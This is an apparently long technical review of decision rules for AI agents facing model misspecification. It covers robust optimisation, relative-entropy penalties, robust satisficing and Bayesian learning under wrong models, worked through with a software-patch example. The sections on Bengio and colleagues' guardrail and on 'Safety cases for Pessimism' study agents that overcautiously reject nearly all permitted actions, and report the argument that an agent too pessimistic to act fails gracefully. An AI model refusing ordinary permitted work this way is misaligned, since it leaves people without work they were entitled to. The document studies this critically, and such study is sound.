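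Kernel distance is the largest difference between the averages that two distributions give to any function in a large family of smooth functions. It does not exclude outcomes to which a model gives zero probability, so it avoids the main weakness of relative entropy. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, show how to compute the worst-case average cost over all distributions within a given radius of a central model. Their method finds a smooth function that is never below the cost, then adds its average under the central model to the radius times a measure of its size and unevenness. A cost that jumps is hard to cover with a smooth function, so kernel distance tends to penalise steep payoffs too.

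### Small doubts over many steps

A weight of 0.1% on an arbitrary model seems harmless for a single decision. If the agent applies it at each of 1,000 steps, the chance that at least one step is arbitrary is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If one bad step can destroy the system, the plan has a 63% chance of destroying it in the worst case. A 1,000-step plan with the same overall payoffs as the patch could tolerate a weight of only about 0.001% per step.

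Many planning methods also add combinations of probabilities that no model in the original set contains. They use *rectangular* sets, in which an imagined adversary picks the worst probabilities for each situation independently. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the most common type, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair.

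For example, take two patches for two separate machines. One model gives patch A a 3% chance of a crash and patch B a 0.2% chance, while the other reverses the figures. Installing both is worth −1.06 + 1.796 = 0.736 under either model, so the unanimity rule approves the pair. A rectangular set also includes a model that gives both patches a 3% chance, under which the pair is worth −2.12. A planner that considers one patch at a time rejects each one.

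*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) warns that letting the adversary choose probabilities separately for each state can produce highly conservative solutions. It proposes sets that link the probabilities in different states through shared factors, and reports much less conservative results. The best policy can be computed efficiently under certain assumptions, but the problem is intractable for general sets.

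*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) proves that, in general, only rectangular sets are compatible with dynamic programming, the standard method of planning backwards one step at a time. Some sets that link errors also work with it under special assumptions about rewards, but in those cases some rectangular set evaluates policies in the same way. A designer who wants to keep the links therefore usually has to evaluate whole plans, which takes much more computation.

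### Moving the centre instead of stretching the set

A set can also be too wide because its centre is in the wrong place. In *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024) calculate the relative-entropy radius a set needs to contain the truth. For many common models, this radius is the relative entropy from the truth to the fitted model, plus a small term for uncertainty about the model's parameters.

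An example in the 2025 paper shows how large this radius can be. A seller orders stock before knowing the demand, then pays 3 for every unsold unit and 8 for every unit short. Demand is usually close to 10 or 60, with equal probability, but the seller's model is a single bell curve. After 20 observations, standard Bayesian inference centres the curve near 35, where demand almost never falls. The 2024 formula gives a radius of about 12 for the set to contain the true distribution, compared with about 0.05 if demand followed a bell curve.

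The error also leads to a worse decision. Someone who trusted the curve centred at 35 would order about 38 units, at an expected cost of about 130. The best order is about 59 units, at an expected cost of about 86.

Dellaporta and colleagues propose DRO-RoBAS, a method intended to choose a better centre for the set so that the set can stay small.

1. Give the observations random weights, many times over, to represent uncertainty about the true distribution.
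2. For each set of weights, find the version of the model that is closest to the weighted data in kernel distance.
3. Average these fitted models to get the centre.
4. Take the worst case over all distributions within a chosen kernel distance of the centre.

In the example with two levels of demand, the fitted models split into two groups, so their average has two peaks even though each model has only one. The older methods, based on relative entropy, needed very large radii and led to conservative orders with high costs on new data. A simpler method, which puts a kernel-distance ball around the raw observations and so has no demand model that could be wrong, did about as well as DRO-RoBAS. Its average cost was slightly lower for most radii below 1, though its costs varied more. In a version with five products, its average cost and variation were both lower.

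DRO-RoBAS had a clearer advantage when some of the training data were misleading. The researchers replaced 0%, 10% or 20% of the training data with outliers, such as demand near 75 when it was normally near 25, and tested the decisions on clean data, repeating each stock-ordering experiment 100 times. DRO-RoBAS gave the best balance between the average cost and its variance with 10% or 20% outliers, but their older Bayesian method did better when there were none.

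The next test used a portfolio of five stocks, with 100 observations and outliers in three of the stocks. The outliers had no visible effect on DRO-RoBAS but harmed the other methods. With 10% outliers, the ball around the raw data did worse at radii below 0.2 and about as well at larger ones.

A smaller example from Dellaporta and colleagues suggests why. They fitted a bell curve to data with 20% outliers, then compared the true distribution with a false one shifted towards the outliers. Measured by relative entropy from the standard Bayesian prediction, the false distribution was closer than the true one (0.18 against 0.38), so any ball around that prediction that contained the truth also contained the false distribution. With the new centre and kernel distance, the truth was closer (0.55 against 0.65). The example changes the centre and the measure together, so it does not show how much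 each contributed.

The method also comes with a guarantee. With high probability, the distance from the centre to the truth is at most

distance from the truth to the closest model + sampling margin.

A set with this radius contains the truth even if the model is wrong. The designer can calculate the sampling margin, but has to estimate the size of the misspecification, which is the distance from the truth to the closest model. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how wrong the model is, instead of the assumption that the truth is in the set.

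The margin is large for small samples. With the Gaussian kernel, a common choice, two distributions can be at most about 1.41 apart. With 20 observations and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives a margin of about 2.1, so the guaranteed set contains every distribution and the agent is again limited to dominance. With 100 observations the margin is about 0.97, but the method's advantage in the portfolio test appeared at radii below 0.2, much smaller than the theorem requires.

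DRO-RoBAS is also slow. On average, it took between 261 and 312 seconds to solve a stock-ordering problem, while the other methods took less than 6. The researchers recommend DRO-RoBAS when misspecification is moderate or high, but acknowledge that the older methods may work better when it is low.

### A guardrail that rejects almost every action

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail widens its set differently, by admitting theories with less evidence behind them. Its parameter α sets how much posterior weight a theory needs to be included, so a smaller α gives a larger set. They tested the effect of changing α on an "exploding bandit", a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options.

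Each option has ten features, which are either on or off. An unknown list determines which features earn a reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, each of which is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. The agent's reward is the number of rewarded features that its chosen option has, plus random noise. A reward above a fixed threshold makes the bandit explode and ends the game, so the agent has an incentive to choose dangerous options. A game lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten options.

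Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare. Raising the permitted chance of harm did not help much, because the guardrail tended to overestimate the danger. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true 50% chance of harm. With intermediate values of α, it did sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than a simpler guardrail that averages over the theories.

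The safety theorem gives some assurance only if α is below 1/1,024, the prior weight of the true theory, but such a small α is very restrictive. At the start, it admits all 1,024 theories, including one in which every feature earns a reward. The explosion threshold works out at about 4.1. If the permitted chance of harm is 10%, an option can pass only if it has at most two features switched on. In about 57% of games no option does, so the game ends before the first move. With a limit of 1%, this happens in about 90% of games.

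The agent then cannot learn that most of the theories are wrong, because it would need to try an option to get the evidence. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. These demonstrations could rule out the most pessimistic theories before the agent has to act.

Small risks also add up over many steps. A comparison guardrail that used the true theory still allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, since a 10% risk at every step means a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 steps. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per step, and even fewer actions would then pass for an agent with a wide set of theories.

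### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer can list the outcomes. One argument holds that no realistic list is complete, and that an honest agent should add a catch-all for everything it has not thought of. The agent cannot say what the catch-all contains, so it has no good basis for giving it one precise probability or value. Its set should therefore include models that treat the catch-all in many different ways, some favouring the action and others the status quo. No action of any importance is then better than the status quo under every model.

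Experience does not easily narrow the catch-all, because people tend to think of the possibilities that interest them or that their colleagues discuss. Engineers who have seen many crashes, for example, may list every way a patch could crash a machine and miss a way it could leak data. The possibilities people think of are a biased sample of what could happen, and people do not know the direction of the bias.

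If the catch-all has a weight of 1%, the patch passes only if, in the cases nobody has foreseen, installing it is on average no more than about 97 worse than not installing it. With a weight of 0.1%, the limit is about 979. The catch-all blocks the patch if the agent cannot rule out a larger difference.

This rejection, like any other under unanimity, does not show that the status quo is better. Leaving the system alone also has unforeseen consequences, and if the default is dangerous, a wide set gives no reason to prefer it.

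One reply is that unforeseen effects are as likely to favour the action as to count against it, so they cancel out. But this treats ignorance of the effects' direction as knowledge that they balance. Averaging over the models in the set has a similar problem, because it requires weights, and the argument started from the agent's lack of a good basis for choosing them.

Another reply is to divide the possibilities into categories that together cover every case, such as "the patch affects only this machine" and "the patch affects other machines". Each category still contains details that nobody has considered. Finer categories reduce this problem, but their number grows exponentially with the number of features used to define them.

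A more practical response is to limit the damage a failure can do. The argument is strongest for someone who judges an action by all its consequences, for everyone and into the far future, but a maintenance agent has a narrower task. If a backup ensures that no failure can cause a loss greater than 10, the patch's lower expectation rises to 1.88, and the patch is blocked only when the weight on an arbitrary model reaches about 16%. The designer then has to show that the backup would work even in situations nobody has foreseen, which may be easier than predicting those situations.

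*Safety cases for Pessimism* offers further defenses of agents that plan for the worst plausible model. In its proposal, an adversary chooses a world-model that gives the agent low rewards and fits the data at most slightly worse than the best model does. The essay accepts that the agent cannot act if the adversary can find a plausible bad outcome for every action. It too suggests adding data from a mentor, which helps with actions like those the mentor has tried, but a new action may still have a plausible bad outcome.

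The essay also suggests being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and using ordinary expected values for everything else. Such an agent would not avoid ferries on Tuesdays just because God might disapprove of them. The set stays small enough to guide action, but the agent has no special protection against dangers outside the chosen questions.

Its third suggestion is to penalise complicated models so that the adversary cannot choose far-fetched disasters. But a real danger may also take a complicated model to describe, and the penalty would remove that model too.

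Finally, the essay argues that an agent too pessimistic to act has failed gracefully, without causing a catastrophe. In the patch example, this holds if the unpatched system is safe. But if attackers are already exploiting the flaw the patch would fix, an agent that waits may lose the system anyway.

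## Penalising distance from the set instead of enlarging it

When a designer widens the set, every distribution in it can block an action, but those still outside have no influence. A more gradual approach considers all distributions but gives each a penalty that grows with its distance from the set. A distribution close to one of the models then matters almost as much as the model itself, while a distant one matters only if it predicts a very large loss.

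Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give this approach an axiomatic basis. They call the members of the agent's set *structured models*, because someone has a substantive reason to propose each of them, as with the five heart-attack calculators. All other distributions are *unstructured models*, which the agent uses only to check what would happen if the structured models were wrong. They take the set as given instead of inferring it from the agent's choices.

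In the most tractable version, which Hansen and Sargent proposed, the agent values an action a at

V(a) = the minimum, over all distributions p, of [expected value of a under p + θ × D(p)],

where D(p) is the relative entropy from p to the closest structured model and θ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Structured models carry no penalty. A smaller θ makes the other distributions cheaper to consider, so the agent worries more about them. As θ grows without limit, the rule becomes maxmin, the case of no concern about misspecification.

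Nobody has to search through all distributions, because the minimum has a closed form. For each structured model, the agent calculates

−θ log(expected value of e^(−payoff/θ) under that model),

and V(a) is the lowest of the results. For the patch under the 1% model, with θ = 100, this is

−100 log(0.99 e^(−0.02) + 0.01 e^1) ≈ 0.24,

so the agent installs the patch. With θ = 50 the figure is −1.24, and the agent refuses.

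At θ = 100, the minimising distribution has a crash probability of about 2.7%. The patch is worth −0.78 under that distribution, but the penalty adds 1.02. A fixed-radius set that included the same distribution would have blocked the patch. At θ = 50, the minimising distribution has a crash probability of about 7.2%. The patch is worth −5.35 there, and the penalty adds only 4.11.

None of the earlier rules could produce the refusal at θ = 50 with these two models, since the patch has a positive expected value under both. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, within their framework, an agent that always follows a ranking that holds under all its models must be a maxmin agent. An agent protected against all its models being wrong must therefore sometimes refuse an option that is better under every one of them. It need not do so often, and if two bets offer the same prizes, an agent with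 the relative-entropy penalty still chooses the one that is at least as likely to win under every model.

### A promise for every distribution

Since V(a) is a minimum over all distributions, it cannot exceed the expression in brackets for any one of them, including the truth. Rearranging gives

true V̄(a) ≥ V(a) − θ × D(truth),

where V̄ is the ordinary expected value. This holds wherever the truth lies.

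| | Maxmin (θ infinite) | θ = 100 | θ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value under the 0.2% model | 1.80 | 1.65 | 1.34 |
| Value under the 1% model | 0.98 | 0.24 | −1.24 |
| Decision | install | install | refuse |
| Lower bound on the patch's value if the true chance is 3% | none | −1.07 | −1.90 |

If the true chance of a crash is 3%, D is about 0.0132. With θ = 100, the bound is 0.24 − 100D, or −1.07 using unrounded figures, and the patch's actual value is −1.06. The agent still installs the patch, as a maxmin agent would, even though doing nothing would be better. The designer can promise only that the loss will be at most 1.07 if the truth is this far from the set.

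To prevent the loss, the designer would have needed a θ below about 82, the value at which V falls to zero. But an agent with such a low θ also refuses the patch when the 1% model is correct, giving up an expected gain of 0.98. At θ = 100, approval guarantees no loss only if D is at most 0.24/100, a limit reached at a crash chance of about 1.77%, while the actual break-even point is 1.96%.

The bound is close at 3% because the true chance of a crash happens to be near the 2.7% in the distribution that produced the minimum. It is looser at higher chances. If the true chance is 10%, the patch is worth −8.2 and the bound is −14.2. If a crash is certain, the bound is about −460, although the agent cannot lose more than 100. The total variation bound, which subtracts the payoff range times the distance, is exact in all these cases.

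Relative entropy is more convenient for repeated decisions because it adds up over independent steps. Suppose the agent installs a patch on each of 50 days and operators restore the system after every crash. Then V is 12.1 and D is 0.66, so the bound is −53.7, while the true total is −53. The total variation bound is about −1,924 when applied to the whole 50-day history at once, so a designer using it would have to apply it to each day separately.

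With relative entropy, replacing the set with its convex hull does not change V, so the designer can also measure D from the hull. If the true chance is 0.6%, both models are false, but D measured from the hull is zero, so the patch is worth at least 0.24.

### What the axioms require

Like the earlier theory that linked unanimity and maxmin, this one gives the agent two rankings. The first is a dominance relation: one action dominates another if its penalised value is at least as high under every structured model. The second determines which action the agent chooses, so it has to rank every pair of actions.

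Two axioms connect the rankings. *Consistency* requires the agent's choices to follow the dominance relation wherever it applies. *Caution* requires the agent to take a sure outcome unless the uncertain action dominates it, which is why the agent uses the lowest of its penalised values. At θ = 50 the patch has penalised values of 1.34 and −1.24, so it does not dominate the status quo, and a cautious agent leaves the system alone.

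Other axioms tie the rankings to the set:

- If every structured model makes it certain that two actions will have the same result, the agent is indifferent between them.
- The agent never values an action above its expected value under a structured model or an average of structured models, and this holds for no other distributions.
- A dominance judgement survives when the agent removes models from its set.
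- An action that dominates another under each model separately also dominates it under the whole set.

With some conditions on continuity and on how it treats mixtures, the agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it follows the penalised criterion for some measure of distance.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, mixing two options with the same sure thing never changes their ranking, whatever the proportions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues require only that the ranking stay the same when the sure thing is swapped for another and the proportions are kept fixed. The size of the stakes can therefore matter. Suppose the patch goes onto two machines that always crash together, which doubles every payoff. At θ = 100 the agent approves the patch for one machine at 0.24 but rejects it for the pair at −2.48. A maxmin agent's value would double from 0.98 to 1.96. Replacing the weaker condition with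 Gilboa and Schmeidler's gives maxmin again, so within this theory an agent cannot worry about misspecification without being sensitive to scale. θ is also in the same units as the payoffs, so a designer who changes those units has to rescale it.

The dominance relation does not guarantee an improvement, even when the truth is in the set. Suppose the agent can give up the patch for a sure 1.7. At θ = 100 the patch's penalised values are 1.65 and 0.24, so the sure 1.7 dominates it. But if the 0.2% model is true, the patch is worth 1.796 and the agent loses about 0.1 by switching, because the patch's penalised value includes a deduction for doubt and the sure option's value does not. To promise an improvement, the designer can apply the formula to the difference between the two options' payoffs in each outcome.

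### When one rare loss decides

Under a distance penalty, a single model can still block an action, because the criterion takes the lowest penalised value across the structured models. Adding the 5% model would therefore still block the patch. A rare catastrophe can also block an action even when every model gives the catastrophe a low probability.

To see why, suppose a model gives probability δ to a loss of L. The distribution that makes this loss certain has a relative entropy of log(1/δ) from the model, so

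V(a) ≤ −L + θ log(1/δ).

If L is the worst possible loss, V(a) is also at least −L. Once L greatly exceeds θ log(1/δ), V(a) is therefore close to the worst case.

An action that gains 2 but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000 has an expected value of 1.99. With θ = 100, the second term is about 1,382 and V is about −8,618, so the agent refuses the action. It would refuse whenever the possible loss exceeded about 989, even though a loss of that size reduces the expected value by only 0.001. Making the loss a thousand times rarer raises this limit only to about 1,680, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the probability. The patch is close to its own limit, since at θ = 100 the agent would refuse it if the loss from a crash exceeded about 109.

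The choice of distance has a large effect. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider the Gini index, which is half the average squared relative difference between two distributions' probabilities. With this penalty, the value under each model is typically the expected payoff minus the payoff's variance divided by 2θ. For the one-in-a-million loss of 10,000, that gives about 1.49, instead of −8,618 under relative entropy, so the agent accepts. The Gini index penalises raising a tiny probability much more heavily. The penalty for raising one in a million to one in ten thousand is about 0.49, compared with 0.04 under relative entropy.

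The corresponding promise is weaker for the same reason. With the Gini index and θ = 100, the patch scores 0.47, but if the true crash chance is 3%, the bound is −1.56 instead of −1.07. A designer who chooses a distance under which possible catastrophes rarely block an action gets less protection if the models have underestimated the chance of a catastrophe.

Another way to weaken the veto is to drop the caution axiom and average the penalised values over the models instead of taking the lowest. With equal weights and θ = 50, the patch scores about 0.05 and passes. The agent no longer believes that any model is correct, so the weights need a new interpretation. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest treating a model's weight as the probability that it is the closest to the truth. The promise also changes, because the penalty now depends on the truth's average distance from the models. For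 a true crash chance of 3%, the lower bound is about −1.62.

### Outcomes that every model rules out

Like a relative-entropy ball, a relative-entropy penalty makes the agent ignore any outcome to which every structured model assigns probability zero, whatever the value of θ. If the patch has a 1% chance of erasing the backups, with a loss of 10,000, and both models assign this probability zero, the agent still values the patch at 0.24. The promise remains formally true, but the true environment is infinitely far from the set, so the lower bound is minus infinity.

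This gap follows from the axiom that the agent is indifferent between actions when their results are identical under all its models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that dropping the axiom permits other distances, which need not be infinite in such cases. Transport distance is one example.

Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, run into the same problem when they use relative entropy to compare the truth with observed data, since the data may lack an outcome that can really happen. One of their results relies on smoothing, which gives a little probability to every outcome on a list. But smoothing can bring back the veto. If the designer gives the loss of the backups a probability of one in a million, the patch's value at θ = 100 drops from 0.24 to about −8,618. The agent would need a θ above about 1,370 to approve even an action that gains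 2 and has no other risk. With θ that high, a true crash chance of 3% would lower the bound by 18, compared with 1.3 at θ = 100.

### Choosing a target first

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, start from the other end. The designer sets a target τ that is somewhat below the best expected value according to a reference distribution, which usually comes from past data. The agent then looks for the action with the smallest number κ such that, for every distribution p,

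expected value under p ≥ τ − κ × distance from p to the reference.

Long and colleagues use *fragility* for κ, the rate at which the guaranteed value falls as the truth moves away from the reference. Most of this literature uses transport distance, but Yan and colleagues show that with relative entropy the condition reduces to the exponential formula above, with κ in place of θ. Under the penalised criterion, the agent fixes the rate and chooses the action with the highest value. In robust satisficing, it instead fixes the value and chooses the action with the lowest rate.

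The patch and the maintenance contract described earlier have almost the same expected value under the second model, but their fragilities differ greatly. With that model as the reference and a target of 0.5, the patch has a fragility of about 138 and the contract about 11,300, so the agent chooses the patch.

Robust satisficing alone is not a safe approval rule, because the status quo always yields 0. If the target is 0 or less, the status quo meets it with a fragility of zero, so the agent never has a reason to act. If the target is above 0, the status quo misses it even when the reference is correct, so the agent must act whenever some action can meet the target, however fragile that action is. With a target of 0.5 and the patch as the only alternative to the status quo, the agent installs the patch at a fragility of 138. A designer who wants the agent to be able to refuse must also set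 a maximum fragility.

Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, use such a limit for a different purpose. They first calculate the fragility needed to reach a target, assuming that a prediction model's estimated coefficients are right. They then choose the decision least affected by errors in those coefficients, while keeping its fragility for a less ambitious target below that level. In tests on wine investments and product pricing, their method earned more on average, at lower risk, than optimising directly on the predictions, and its advantage was largest when data were scarce. Long and colleagues also reported better results on new data, for investment portfolios and stock levels across a network. These tests support the method as a remedy for overconfident estimates, which are a less severe problem than a wrong set of models.

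### How it compares with a fixed radius

Advocates of robust satisficing point out that a fixed-radius method guarantees nothing if the true distribution is outside the radius, while their method's guarantee covers every distribution. This is a fair comparison of the two theorems, but the two methods often select the same decision, which then has the same value whichever method selected it.

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, prove that, under certain convexity and continuity conditions, at least one optimal satisficing decision is also optimal for some fixed radius. They call satisficing methods "robust formulations in disguise". In their example, a company chooses a location for a hub to serve scattered customers. Setting the target cost 4% above the lowest predicted cost leads to the same location as a fixed radius of 0.1, so a company that chooses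 this target also implicitly chooses a radius.

A good target for satisficing can still be easier to choose than a good radius. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, fitted a linear model to data with true coefficients of 2 and −1 and tested it on data with coefficients of 1.8 and −0.9. At their best settings, the two methods had similar errors. When the radius or target was up to 15% away from its best value, the mean squared error could reach 0.30 with a fixed radius but only 0.125 with satisficing. Every target in this problem has a matching radius that gives the same solution, so satisficing makes a good solution easier to find but does not produce better ones.

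They also compared satisficing with simply trusting the data. Satisficing did better with small samples and under large shifts, but its advantage shrank as the sample grew. Under very small shifts, it did about as well or slightly worse.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare a fixed radius with satisficing when the world changes after training. If the designer simply trusts the data, the bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to the whole shift. A fixed radius removes the part of the shift inside the radius from the bound but adds some loss due to caution. Satisficing keeps the whole shift in the bound but multiplies it by a smaller number, and it gives a worse result when nothing changes.

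In one of their examples, the agent chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of |1 − xz|, where z has always been 1 in the data. Trusting the data gives x = 1, and so does the fixed-radius method with any radius below 1. Satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. If z stays at 1, the loss is 0 for x = 1 and 0.6 for x = 0.4. If z moves to 3, the loss is 2 for x = 1 but only 0.2 for x = 0.4. Kurtz and van Parys's theorem still applies, because at a radius of 1 every choice of x has the same worst-case loss. The satisficing choice is therefore one of the fixed-radius solutions, but the fixed-radius method gives no reason to prefer it.

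Which method has the better bound depends on what the designer knows about the shift. If the designer knows its size but not its direction, a radius of that size is sure to cover it, so the fixed-radius method has the advantage. If the designer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, satisficing can do better, because its protection does not stop at a fixed radius. In a stock-ordering problem where demand rose by an uncertain amount, satisficing had lower total costs when early orders were cheap and the designer had badly underestimated the rise. Its advantage narrowed as early orders became more expensive, and reversed when the designer had overestimated the rise.

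### Choosing θ or the target

According to Hansen and Sargent, an agent that considers only its best guess may ignore real dangers, while one that considers only bad outcomes may adopt extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. The axioms do not determine how to make this trade-off, so the designer has to choose θ on other grounds.

The target can depend on the amount of data. Sim and colleagues suggest setting it at the best estimated value minus a multiple of its standard error. Suppose 1% of test installations crash. The patch's payoff then has a standard deviation of about 10.1, so after 400 tests, subtracting one standard error gives a target of 0.98 − 0.51 = 0.47. After 100 tests the target is about −0.03, which is below the status quo, so the agent leaves the system alone.

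Data can also limit how far away the truth is likely to be. Yan and colleagues use the fact that, with finitely many outcomes and a large sample, twice the sample size times the relative entropy from the truth to the data approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. If 10 of 1,000 test installations crash, the truth is within about 0.0019 of the observed frequencies with 95% confidence. At θ = 100 the patch is then worth at least 0.24 − 0.19 = 0.05, so the designer can promise no loss with roughly 95% confidence.

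Both calculations cover only sampling error, so they fail if the test machines differ from the real ones. Li, Mao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. They therefore use outside information to choose the target. They guess the new conditions and calculate how well the decision made by trusting the data would do under them. If the designer guesses a 1.5% chance of a crash, the target is 0.47, the patch's value under that guess. If the guess is 3%, the target is −1.06, and the agent keeps the status quo.

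The main objection to penalised rules is that the assumption they seem to drop returns in the choice of θ or the target. Kurtz and van Parys object that the satisficing guarantee is relative to an arbitrary target. The same objection applies to the promise attached to θ. It holds for every distribution, but no one can decide whether to install the patch from a guarantee of "at least 0.24 minus 100 times an unknown distance". To get a usable number, the designer has to claim that the truth is within some distance of the set, and the guarantee then depends on that claim as it previously depended on the truth being in the set.

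The objection is right about the claim, but the new claim allows every model in the set to be false, and a small error in it causes only a small error in the guarantee. A designer who claims a distance of 0.010 when the true distance is 0.013 overstates the patch's guaranteed value by about 0.3. If the designer instead assumes that the true environment is in the set, the proof gives no bound when that assumption fails. The designer should state the claimed distance next to the guarantee, because it cannot be worked out from θ alone.

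Kurtz and van Parys also show that robust satisficing can have no solution. In a version of the hub problem where customers can be arbitrarily far away and costs grow with the square of the distance, no finite fragility is large enough. They propose comparing the agent with an ideal planner who knows how large the error may be but not its direction. For each error size, they calculate how much worse the agent's worst case is than the planner's, and they choose the decision that keeps this gap small across all sizes.

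Their method needs a range of error sizes but no target. If the designer allows errors of any size, the patch's worst case can be 100 below that of a planner who would have left the system alone. The status quo's worst case is never more than 0.98 below the planner's, so an agent choosing between the two keeps the status quo. It installs the patch only if the designer rules out crash chances above about 2.9%.

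## Following the set as it learns, and testing whether it has failed

As an agent learns, it gives less weight to models that predict badly and eventually stops consulting them. This usually makes the agent more useful, since a far-fetched pessimistic model no longer blocks every action. But it can also invalidate a guarantee that held at the start.

### When learning removes the cautious model

Suppose the agent has two models of the patch, one with a 1% chance of a crash and one with a 10% chance, and the true chance is 3%. The patch is worth 0.98 under the first model, −8.2 under the second and −1.06 in reality. The truth lies in the convex hull of the two models. The patch's value under the 10% model is low enough that an agent using unanimity or maxmin leaves the system alone, which is correct.

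The agent now watches the patch go onto other people's machines. Each clean installation raises the log-odds of the 1% model over the 10% model by about 0.095, and each crash lowers them by about 2.3, so one crash cancels roughly 24 clean installations. At a true rate of 3% there are 32 clean installations for every crash. The average shift per installation is

0.97 × 0.0953 − 0.03 × 2.303 ≈ 0.023

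in favour of the 1% model. After 300 installations the expected log-odds are 7, or about 1,100 to 1. If the agent drops any model that explains the data less than a thousandth as well as the best one, it drops the 10% model. The lower expectation jumps from −8.2 to 0.98, and the agent installs a patch that loses money on average.

This can happen with ordinary data, since nine crashes in 300 installations is exactly 3%. Chance can delay the mistake. The 10% model still passes the cut-off about 41% of the time after 300 installations, but only about 12% of the time after 1,000, and the probability keeps falling towards zero. A stricter cut-off also only delays the mistake. With a cut-off of one in a million, the agent drops the model after about 590 installations instead of 300.

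The 10% model loses weight because it predicts crashes less accurately than the 1% model. The agent needed it because its error was in the safe direction, which the updating rule ignores. This happens whenever the true chance lies between 1.96%, where the patch breaks even, and just under 4%, where the two models fit equally well. Bengio and colleagues proved that a true model rarely loses much of its weight, but that guarantee doesn't hold for a false model, however cautious it is.

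The convex hull result doesn't help either, because over many installations it applies only if the truth is an average of the models' probabilities for whole histories, and no such average predicts a steady 3%. Adding a 3% model would fix the example, since the data would then favour the truth, but a designer with this problem doesn't know to add it.

### Where beliefs settle

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when every model is wrong, a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on a set he called the asymptotic carrier. For independent observations, this set consists of the models with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. For the patch, the relative entropy is about 0.013 for the 1% model and 0.037 for the 10% model, and the difference is the drift of 0.023 per installation. The carrier can contain several models, and Berk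 gave an example in which beliefs keep shifting among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters and gave conditions that determine how fast beliefs concentrate.

An agent that holds several sets of beliefs can try to guard against error with a rule such as maxmin, which uses the least favourable of them, but the beliefs may come to agree as the agent learns. *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) studies an agent with a finite list of basic models and several priors, each of which weights the list differently. Each prior produces its own prediction, and these predictions serve as the model set. The paper proves that the predictions converge whenever one basic model, which need not be true, eventually fits the data better than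 every other, provided that each prior gives it some weight.

In one of their examples, the agent believes that an urn holds three balls, one or two of them white. One prior gives the two cases equal weight, and the other gives two white balls a weight of 3/4. In fact 3/5 of the balls are white. After 50 draws with replacement, 30 of them white, the data favour two white balls over one by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. With either prior, the agent now predicts white with a probability of almost 2/3, but the true probability is 3/5.

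Massari (2020), in *Ambiguity, Robust Statistics, and Raiffa's Critique*, concludes that cautious rules that use several priors are more robust to misspecification than ordinary expected utility, but share the fragility of Bayesian learning. In some problems a cautious agent keeps choosing uncertain options when options with known odds would have a higher average payoff.

For example, a maxmin agent could be offered a choice before each draw from the urn between a sure 65 and a ticket that pays 100 if the ball is white. At the start, the ticket's lower expectation is 50, so the agent takes the sure 65. After the 50 draws, the lower expectation is 66.6, so the agent switches to the ticket. The ticket's true expected value is 60, so from then on the agent loses an average of 5 per draw compared with taking the sure 65.

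Disagreement can also last forever. If the draws alternate between white and red, the two cases fit equally well after every second draw, and the predictions for white keep returning to 50% and 58%. Marinacci and Massari point out that exact ties are rare when the list is finite and draws are independent, but they hesitate to say the same of lasting disagreement, because decades of stock-market data have not been enough to identify one model of returns.

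A richer list of models does not preserve the disagreement. *When does ambiguity fade away?* (Massari and Newton, 2020) studies priors that cover a whole continuous family, such as every possible bias of a coin. Under mild conditions on the priors, their predictions converge to one another on every sequence in which the frequency of heads stays away from 0 and 1. This happens even if the frequency swings between 30% and 70% forever. No fixed bias describes such a coin, but the predictions all follow the running frequency. So agreement among an agent's beliefs after a lot of data is not evidence that any of them is right.

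### When the agent's actions produce the data

In the examples so far, the data don't depend on what the agent does. More often, the agent sees only the results of its own choices, so the model that fits best depends on what it chose. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such an agent's behaviour can settle. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's action is best given its beliefs, and it gives weight only to the models that best fit the data the action generates. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the idea to environments whose state changes over time, and adds a stricter version for behaviour that persists when the agent occasionally experiments.

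*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a simple case. A taxpayer can earn 1 or 2. The average tax rate is 25% on the lower income and 50% on the higher one, and earning the higher income takes effort worth 0.4. After tax and effort, the lower income leaves 0.75 and the higher one 0.6. But the taxpayer believes the tax is flat and tries only to learn the rate. While earning 2, the taxpayer sees a rate of 50%, concludes that earning 1 would leave 0.5, and keeps earning 2. Someone who earned 1 would see a rate of 25%, expect 1.1 from earning 2, and switch, so earning 2 is the only stable choice even though it leaves the taxpayer worse off.

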